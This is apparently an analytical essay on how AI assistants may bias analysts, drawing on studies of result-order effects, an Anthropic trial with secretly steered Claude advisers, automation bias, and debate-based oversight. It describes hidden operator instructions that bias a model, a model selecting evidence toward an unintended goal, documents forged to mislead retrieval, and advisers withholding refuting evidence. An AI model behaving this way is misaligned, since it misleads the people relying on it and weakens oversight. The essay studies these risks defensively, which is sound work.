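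An ACH table can hide evidence as well as explanations. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which an analyst writes two competing judgments and evaluates both against a collection of documents. Suppose an assistant kept such a comparison readable by leaving out every item that fits both judgments equally well. Those items don't help the analyst choose between the two, but they could help test a hypothesis that isn't listed. In a table that compares only weapons smuggling with lawful trade, the assistant might leave out a record of the tariff on each goods code because it looks neutral, even though it is the best test of duty evasion.

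Testing a hypothesis well means looking for results that would prove it wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a version of a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether they fit. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear yes to that and every similar set, even if the rule is just that the numbers increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because the answer would be yes even though the set breaks the guessed rule.

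Many of the models mostly proposed sets that fitted their own guess. Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned before answering, tried about seven sets that fitted its guess for every one that didn't, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was about three to two, and it found the rule in 73%. Prompts that psychologists had designed for people, such as an instruction to try the opposite of the last example, raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The game also favours players who test sets that don't fit their guess, because its rules are generally broad. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, a set that fits the guess can also expose the error.

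### Does AI narrow or widen an analysis?

MITRE criticizes AI for doing little to find contrary evidence. That criticism is based on tools that learn from things people have already identified, such as heavy equipment in aerial photographs, and then find more of the same. It applies less well to language models, because an analyst can ask one for other explanations.

There is some evidence that language models are good at analyzing alternative explanations. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study that rated the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the standards for US intelligence analysis. Analysis of alternatives was among the highest-rated tasks, but the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. They may therefore widen the list of explanations while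 giving the analyst little help in judging which ones the evidence supports.

An assistant could also give each analyst more explanations to consider while leaving the whole office with fewer. Suppose ten analysts working alone would each think of four explanations, for a total of twelve different ones. If they all start from the same assistant's list of six, each has more explanations than before, but the office may have only half as many. Analysts who start from the same list are also less likely to discover a missing explanation by disagreeing with each other.

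### What comes first, and what gets buried

The order of search results can change a model's answer even when the results are the same. Xiao and Yu gave models a page of three results, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral, and then swapped the first two. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had both resisted the user's wrong suggestion, so a model that resists its user's errors may still be misled by the order of results.

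Opus 5 seems to have gone wrong by stopping too soon. It gave the misleading answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right answer, but in 43% of the runs where it did not. When Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence, the order of the evidence made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The models that had to search were allowed only three searches or document openings in total, which is a tight limit, but an assistant working on an archive of millions of files will also leave nearly all of them unopened.

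The models received all the evidence in full, but it was only five very short documents, which are much easier to use evenly than hundreds of pages. A model with a long input may draw heavily on some parts of it and hardly at all on others. Search can also be uneven. According to *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), search models can favour short documents, matches near the beginning and literal repetition of the query over a passage that contains the answer. A remark about the faulty port scale, on page 30 of a maintenance report, would do badly on all three counts.

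An assistant's input also includes its own earlier work. Xiao and Yu tested whether models would switch to a more promising line of search after reading a record of ten earlier steps. Qwen3-Next switched in every run with no record, in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps, and in only 23.5% after ten steps down a dead end. Irrelevant steps made no difference to the other models, but the dead end reduced switching by 4 to 17 percentage points in seven of them. It didn't matter whether the record described the work as the model's own or somebody else's. An assistant that has spent weeks on the arms broker may therefore keep returning to him, and starting a fresh session could help more than telling it to keep an open mind.

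### Gaps in the archive and planted documents

An assistant with none of these faults would still reproduce the faults of the archive. Suppose two companies each ship 1,000 containers and misdeclare the weight of 5% of them. The first company's port weighs every container, and the second's weighs one in ten. The archive will show 50 misdeclared weights for the first company and about 5 for the second. An assistant that ranks companies by this count will put the first far above the second, though both misdeclare at the same rate.

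Dividing by the number of containers weighed would correct this, provided somebody recorded that number. Other gaps are harder to fix. The phones seized in the freight case belong to people investigators already suspected, so the archive has no private messages from ordinary freight companies for comparison. Phrases that look like code might be normal in the trade. A better language model can't supply the missing messages, but it may well produce a more convincing account of the messages it has.

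An adversary can also add false documents. Dover, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Intelligence*, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation, because the field hasn't worked out how to avoid being gamed. He offers no measurements, but the experiments on search and order suggest how this could work. A forger could write a short document that names the company in its first line and repeats the words an analyst is likely to search for. If it reached the top of the results, it could have a similar effect to the misleading document in Xiao and Yu's test. Xiao and Yu warn that people could use result order to steer models towards wrong answers.

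Planted material can also make a guilty party look innocent. If the freight company were smuggling, it might plant a series of emails complaining about the port scale. The assistant would quote them accurately, and an analyst who opened them would find that they matched the summary. The analyst would need evidence from outside the emails, such as the port's maintenance records, to expose the forgery.

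### Telling accident from intent

Some steering is deliberate. An assistant's operator can bias it with a few lines of instructions that the analyst never sees, for example to treat one company's explanations as credible. A model could also select evidence to serve a goal its developers didn't intend it to have.

The analyst can rarely tell either of these from an accident by looking at the results. Suppose an assistant with a planted bias shows five suspicious items 95% of the time, and one with a badly designed search does so 90% of the time. Seeing five suspicious items then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 in favour of a planted bias, which is almost no evidence. Asking the assistant why it chose those items may not help either, since it can easily write a plausible reason in both cases.

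An analyst can learn more about the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the answer changes when the question no longer reveals the analyst's suspicion, sycophancy is a likely cause. If shuffling the documents changes the answer, the model is sensitive to their order. If searching for the opposite claim brings up new evidence, the first search was too narrow. An answer that passes all three tests may still reflect gaps in the archive, planted documents or a bias in the instructions.

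The remedies also differ. Wording a question neutrally reduces sycophancy but does nothing about a forged email. A model from another company might not share the first one's bias, but if both search the same archive, neither will find records that it lacks. Filling those gaps requires collecting more records, while catching forgeries requires checking where documents came from. Somebody with access has to read the model's instructions to find a bias in them, and an aim the model acquired in training wouldn't appear there.

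Deliberate steering is also harder to catch because it can be selective. A bias that applies to only one company would not show up in tests that use other companies. The agency could replace the freight company's name with an invented one throughout the file and ask the same question again. If the answer changed, the name must have mattered, but the cause could be either a hidden instruction or something the model had learned about the company from old news reports.

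## How often do experts follow the assistant, and do they notice?

In Anthropic's study *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional data analysts went with the option their AI assistant favoured 86% of the time. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the analyst's assistant would favour. According to the paper, the AI writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing the common assumption that experienced analysts can notice an assistant's lean and correct for it, in which case the lean would do little harm.

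### The choices in the trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the trial in full. The participants all practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate what caused a result from what merely accompanied it. A fictional farming cooperative had been running an advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. About 40% of members had chosen to sign up, according to 新智元's detailed Chinese account of the trial, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board would pay for the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but didn't say how to measure productivity.

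Each analyst therefore had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. The options below come from the study's design diagram, as reproduced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). The percentages come from 新智元.

| What the analyst had to choose | One option | The other option | Went with the assistant's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
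| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms to assess | Only those that signed up | The whole membership | 81% |

The choice of comparison method, for example, can affect the estimate. If the best-run farms signed up first, a direct comparison could mistake their existing lead for an effect of the service, and statistical adjustment might not remove all of that error. Difference-in-differences avoids this problem by comparing how much each group improved, but its estimate is wrong if the two groups were already improving at different rates. A competent analyst could defend either method. According to 新智元, each of the four choices could shift the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to move it across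 the board's threshold.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The assistant had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to adopt the option picked by the coin as its own view, raise the matter when the analysis got there, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

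### What the analysts did

Since the coin was fair, analysts who ignored the assistant would still have matched its lean half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore also measured how much the lean changed analysts' choices. They took the share of analysts who chose an option when the assistant favoured it and subtracted the share who chose it when the assistant favoured the alternative. The difference averaged 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. This is consistent with the 86%, because if the lean determined 72 of every 100 choices and had no effect on the other 28, half of those 28 would match it by chance, giving 86 matches in total.

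In 38 cases, an analyst had a view before the assistant gave its opinion. The analyst switched sides 60% of the time when the assistant disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. Thirty-eight cases are too few to give a precise rate, but a difference of over 50 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan. Claude wrote the code for it, then argued for a different option on two of the four choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

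In 77% of decisions, the assistant gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers attribute the assistant's influence to "making the case for only one option", since it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The students in the earlier jury experiments also read one-sided evidence, but they knew it was one side of a lawsuit, whereas these analysts were reading advice from what seemed to be a neutral colleague.

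### From small choices to the recommendation

The coin also decided which recommendation the assistant favoured, but this had less effect. When the assistant favoured rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. The registered estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points, with p = 0.069, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the assistant's lean had no effect, above the conventional 5% threshold. The trial therefore didn't establish a direct effect on recommendations, but with only 50 analysts it could easily have missed one. The lean also seemed to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110).

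The effect was weaker partly because little was left to decide by then. The assistant had already influenced the analyst's estimate, and the recommendation mostly depended on whether that estimate exceeded 3% to 4%. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

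A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the estimate starts at the board's threshold, the choice of productivity measure moves it two points up or down, and each of the other three choices moves it one point up or down. An analyst recommends rolling out if the estimate ends above the threshold. If analysts follow each of the assistant's leans 86% of the time, independently of the others, someone who knew only the four coin flips could predict 82% of the recommendations. The exact match with the trial is luck, because the effect sizes are invented, but the model shows that the trial's 82% needs no special explanation. If analysts follow the assistant on most of the small choices, it will usually determine the result, even if it offers no opinion on the final question.

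The 82% is an exploratory result, not one of the four estimates the researchers had registered. They could have looked for a link between leans and recommendations in many ways, and they had at most 50 recommendations to test, so the figure could well be lower if the study were repeated. The effect on the four choices was registered and is much firmer.

A customs analyst makes the same sort of choices, such as whether to count wrong weights per shipment or per tonne, whether to compare the freight company with the whole port or with other exporters of machine parts, and how many years of records to include. None of these looks like a decision about smuggling. Turner, a data scientist, points out that an analysis can look sound, with every calculation correct, while depending heavily on judgment calls its author barely considered. A reviewer who checks such an analysis for mistakes won't find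 any.

### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice in a questionnaire, without being able to reread their conversation with the assistant. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated arguments that the assistant had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the assistant in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the assistant's. According to KIberblick, nobody guessed that someone had set the assistant's opinions in advance.

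The analysts' confidence ratings also wouldn't have helped a supervisor pick out those who had followed every lean. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (a conclusion they would stake their professional reputation on), these analysts averaged 71, and those who had gone against at least one lean averaged 73.

The questionnaire asked participants for their reasons but not where those reasons came from, so the 15% doesn't prove that the other 85% didn't notice the assistant's influence. Someone persuaded by an argument will naturally give it as their reason. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a reader of the finished analysis sees what looks like independent reasoning, and can't tell from it that the argument came from the assistant or that the analyst would probably have argued the other way if the coin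 flip had gone differently.

### How far the result carries over

The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An officer who has worked on port fraud for twenty years might give up a settled view less easily. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing a favourable analysis. The 72-point effect is too large to depend on that choice, but the 17-point effect might.

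The assistant was also instructed to favor one side, which could make the effect larger than in everyday use. But it still showed a consistent preference in a check without that instruction, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. There is no evidence that those options were better than the alternatives.

In the trial, a coin flip gave different analysts different leans, so their errors of judgment would partly cancel out across the group. In an office where everyone uses the same model, a consistent lean would make those errors add up. If analysts working alone would divide evenly between two methods, five of them would all choose the same one 6% of the time. If each followed a shared lean 86% of the time, all five would agree 47% of the time, and a manager could mistake their agreement for five independent confirmations. The researchers warn of such false consensus, according to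 *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the assistant's suggestion, for example by measuring yield per hectare, was neither a mistake nor over-reliance. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether people also follow an assistant when it is wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in ordinary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Some advisers were neutral, and others had secret instructions to promote an inferior option.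 The steering multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The largest shift was 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

In the financial decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds of steering adviser. Participants were five to eight times as likely to withhold that rating from a steering adviser as from a neutral one, so an agency that relied on user feedback to detect steering would learn something from complaints. But most users of a steering adviser still called it helpful, so their praise is almost no evidence that it was honest. The participants were members of the public choosing consumer products, so the experiment is weak evidence of how trained analysts would do.

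Doctors also follow bad advice, even though they have more information to judge it by. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases would have been 23 to 28 points lower. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output.

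That comparison shows how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than with good advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better alone, because both groups used the model. Some of the 14 points may reflect missing help rather than harm from the errors. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a design that can separate the two. Its clinicians treated one randomly selected case without any advice, and the researchers also calculated how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI's advice. With both benchmarks, researchers can test whether people using an assistant do better than the assistant alone, and whether they do better than they would unaided.

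Fingerprint examiners are the closest parallel to steering by selection. When police find a print at a crime scene, software searches a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner compares them by eye. FBI examiners were working from such a list when they wrongly matched the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a print from the 2004 Madrid bombings. *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested how the order of the list affects examiners' judgments. The researchers slipped 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each into the normal casework of 23 examiners and changed where the true match appeared.

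The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, it was more often someone near the top of the list, even when the right person was further down. Examiners could inspect all 15 prints, and the software provided no assessment beyond the ranking.

The examiners had a sensible reason to favour the top of the list. In ordinary casework the software usually ranks a true match highly, so the first few candidates deserve more time than the last few. The experiment broke that pattern, and the examiners weren't told. The doctors also had reason to trust their model, because they were used to one that is right far more than half the time. Such experiments measure what happens when an assistant fails, but they don't show that trusting it was a bad policy.

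### Does expertise help?

Expertise offers some protection when the assistant gives a plainly wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%.

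Older evidence on breast scans suggests the opposite. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional readers who interpreted scans with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. The software can harm skilled readers more because they might have found a subtle tumour alone, but may stop looking where it has marked nothing. This is an error of omission, whereas the experts in the other study were resisting a visible suggestion. The result deserves some caution because it comes from only six readers.

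In the Anthropic trial, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the assistant's influence, according to IT之家. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the participants varied little in expertise. All had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% called themselves proficient or expert. The trial also didn't test whether they could catch a wrong answer, because neither option was wrong.

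Experts may work differently even if they are no less suggestible. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI tool on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the tool's output, and they finished less as a result. An agency that judged its analysts by the number of reports they completed would therefore reward delegation over careful checking.

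Requarth distinguishes the skill of noticing that a suggestion is wrong from the skill of noticing that your sense of the whole problem has shifted. This distinction fits most of these results. Expertise trains the first skill, so a fraud specialist would immediately reject a claim that a goods code doesn't exist, but might not notice that, over three weeks with the assistant, a question about customs duty had become one about missiles.

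Experts can also be worse at admitting influence. In an experiment Requarth describes, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. Both groups' valuations followed the asking prices equally closely. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgment. Anthropic's analysts were similarly fluent in explaining choices that a coin flip had largely determined.

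Knowing about AI doesn't seem to help people notice its influence. In one study, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. In another, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views on topics such as the death penalty, and warning them in advance made no difference. Enke's one-line hint about hidden numbers worked much better, perhaps because it told people exactly what to allow for.

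### When following the assistant is rational

Defenders of AI assistants can fairly reply that if the assistant is right more often than the analyst, the analyst should usually follow it, even though some of those decisions will turn out wrong. Counting only the failures makes a sound policy look foolish. The Anthropic trial gives this view some support. Of the eleven recruits who chose to work without the assistant, six made serious errors of method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the assistant and 65 with it. The eleven were not a random group, so the assistant may not explain the whole difference, but an agency would be reckless to ignore a gap that large.

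Suppose an analyst is right in about 75% of cases and an assistant in about 90%. Each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, the results are as follows.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Analyst wrong | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The analyst and the assistant disagree in 30 of every 100 cases, and the assistant is right in 22.5 of those, or three out of four. An analyst who always follows the assistant is right 90% of the time. One who follows it in only half of the disagreements is right 82.5% of the time. That is 7.5 fewer correct answers per 100 cases, even though resisting the assistant may feel like good professional practice.

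Whether an analyst should follow a more accurate assistant also depends on whether the assistant is flagging a company or clearing it. Suppose that only ten of 100 companies are smuggling, and that the analyst's 75% accuracy and the assistant's 90% apply equally to smugglers and lawful companies. The assistant will flag nine smugglers and nine lawful companies, so a flag is right only half the time. If the analyst, judging independently, thinks a flagged company is lawful, the chance that it is smuggling falls to 25%, and the analyst should overrule the assistant even though it is more accurate overall. When the assistant clears a company that the analyst suspects, the assistant is right 96% of the time.

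Raiding a lawful firm and missing an arms shipment cause very different harms, so an agency might investigate a company with a 25% chance of smuggling and accept the false alarms. But the analyst needs a correct probability to weigh those harms.

### Systematic errors

So far the assistant's errors have been scattered at random. If they are systematic, its average accuracy can hide a category in which it always fails. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 cases right but mistakes all ten duty evaders for weapons smugglers. Its accuracy is still 90%. An analyst who knows about this weakness can follow it on the 90, decide the other ten alone, and reach 97.5% accuracy. If the analyst knows only the 90% figure, they will follow the assistant every time and get every duty evader wrong.

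The mix of cases can also change. If duty evaders rise to 25% of the caseload, the assistant's accuracy falls to 75%, no better than the analyst's. At 40%, it falls to 60%, and an analyst who keeps following it does much worse than one who works alone. Adversaries can cause such a change deliberately. Smugglers who discover what kind of shipment the assistant always clears will send more of that kind, so accuracy measured on last year's cases is an unreliable guide to this year's.

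Systematic errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. If five analysts are each right 75% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, the same as the assistant. The agency could do better by combining the two. By Bayes' rule, with both answers equally likely to begin with, the assistant's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9 and an analyst's has a ratio of 3, so the assistant's opinion should count exactly as much as two analysts' opinions. If the agency gives the assistant two votes and each of the five analysts one, the majority is right 95% of the time. If the analysts all defer to the assistant, accuracy stays at 90% however many of them there are.

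If every analyst follows the assistant, the office can make about twice as many errors as it would with a combined vote, because nobody contributes an independent view any more. This can happen even when following the assistant is the best policy for each analyst. An agency can keep those independent views by having analysts record a judgment before they see the assistant's advice. The twofold figure assumes that the analysts' errors are independent. Colleagues with the same training and files will share some errors, so the true gain from voting would be smaller.

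### Spotting some of the errors

Analysts do not have to choose between following an assistant always and ignoring it. They can follow it unless something looks wrong. Suppose the analyst flags a share d of the assistant's wrong answers and, by mistake, a share a of its right ones. The analyst decides the flagged cases alone, with the usual accuracy of 75%, and accepts the rest. The overall accuracy is then

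0.90 + 0.10 × d × 0.75 − 0.90 × a × 0.25

The second term is the errors put right, and the third is the correct answers spoiled.

| Assistant's errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| 60% | 10% | 92% |
| 60% | 30% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 89% |

Review improves accuracy only if the analyst is more than three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. An analyst who becomes suspicious of everything after reading about automation bias will catch more errors but do worse overall. The required ratio rises as the assistant improves. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, the analyst has to be more than 16 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, because there are few errors to catch and many more correct answers that the analyst could change to wrong ones.

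The most experienced radiologists, who could see the whole scan, were right on 46% of the scans where the suggestion was wrong, so people can reach this standard when they can examine the material. A customs analyst who has seen only the documents that the assistant selected may have no way to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, because both come with genuine records and a good argument. Suppose the analyst would flag 60% of the errors after reading the full archive but only 20% after reading the assistant's selection, and would flag 10% of correct answers either way. Reviewing only the selection would then lower accuracy from 90% to 89%.

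## How well do people judge when only the AI has read the material?

In some experiments, a judge has to answer questions about a text that only an adviser can read, like a customs analyst who can't open the archive. In the two best-known experiments, human judges got about three-quarters of two-choice questions right with one skilled adviser, and 84% to 88% right when a second adviser argued for the other answer.

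The experiments come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In "consultancy", one adviser, a person or an AI model, argues for an answer the researchers assigned, which is wrong half the time. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers, one of which is right. Software may check the advisers' quotations against the text and mark the genuine ones.

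According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The main difference is that an ordinary assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right much more than half the time.

### From human advisers to AI advisers

In the first experiments, judges showed no benefit from reading opposing arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or wrong answer to questions about them (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose the answer they argued for, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story.

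With the story alone, the judges got 62.5% to 70.2% right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding short passages that the writers had selected for each side raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. When the judges had both the passages and the writers' arguments, their accuracy was 67.7% to 71.7%. The passages helped, but the arguments seemed to have either no effect or a slightly harmful one.

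In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then added a reply to each argument and gave 16 strong judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and passages were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Those who also read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also confidently wrong more often, although this stopped when the researchers made it more worthwhile to abstain.

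In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story themselves. The 19 participants, 12 of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as advisers and judges. A judge saw only the advisers' arguments and verified quotations from the story, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

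Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, that implies judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. Judges' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

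These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Parrish and colleagues compared opposing arguments with a quick look at the story and passages from both sides, while Michael and colleagues compared them with a single advocate. Hearing from an opponent can correct for a one-sided adviser and still help people no more than reading the material would.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the adviser and found no advantage for debate: judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for consultancy. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), probably because it was bad at arguing convincingly for false answers, so the result offers little reassurance about better models.

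In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI advisers more persuasive by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that a model rated most convincing. Twenty-one human judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while people with no adviser were right 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that someone who can read the story should get at least 89% right, so the judges of debates came fairly close.

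Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, judges were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting judges question the advisers during the debate made no difference to accuracy.

AI judges in the same experiment did worse than human judges. The best-performing setup reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54% with a single adviser (consultancy) and 48% with no adviser. AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Human judges tended to be underconfident after a debate, while the AI judges were overconfident.

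In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges, on nine sets of questions. Debate again beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the answers the AIs had to argue for. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone for all but the weakest judge model. But every judge model did best when it could read the article, so an agency that can give someone access to the files should do that before it sets up a debate about them. On questions with no hidden text, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

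### Newer models and stronger beliefs

The judges of the science fiction stories started with no opinion, whereas a customs analyst usually has a suspicion before asking for help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people through an online panel to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones.

 

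The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61% to 60%.

The consultancy average hides how much worse judges did when the adviser was wrong. When the groups that Rahman and colleagues report are combined, judges were right in 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy, compared with 10 in debates.

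*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure, and that false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. An analyst who has read none of the files is likely to be unsure, and so may be persuaded by a false claim as easily as by a true one.

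Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a more recent adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments had 507 human participants. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it near 50%. Nine of those 17 points only brought the debate group up to chance. Judges' confidence helped identify the more accurate verdicts. In the combined debate and group-discussion data, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

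These are the results for human judges.

| Experiment | Advisers | Before or without advice | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (one adviser), 41% (two) | 49% | 58% |

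The lower figures in the last two rows don't show that newer models make worse advisers. The questions were different, many participants began with false beliefs, and Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

AI judges were less consistent in Carro and colleagues' tests. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. An agency therefore can't assume that a debate that helps its analysts would also help an AI model used in their place.

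### Why an opponent helps

In consultancies, judges' most common mistake was failing to get the decisive evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. This contributed to 52% of judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human advisers and 74% in Khan and colleagues' consultancies with AI advisers. The adviser quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the adviser was withholding it.

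An opponent gains by showing what the first adviser left out. If one adviser argues that the freight company's wrong weights point to smuggling, an adviser arguing for lawful trade has a strong reason to quote the port engineer's note about the faulty scale. The analyst also learns something when the opponent shows nothing. Suppose the analyst thinks it 50% likely that the archive contains a document that would refute the smuggling case, and that an opponent would find and show such a document 80% of the time. If the opponent shows nothing, the probability that one exists falls to 17%. If the only adviser is the one arguing for smuggling, the probability stays at 50%, because that adviser would show no such document whether or not one existed.

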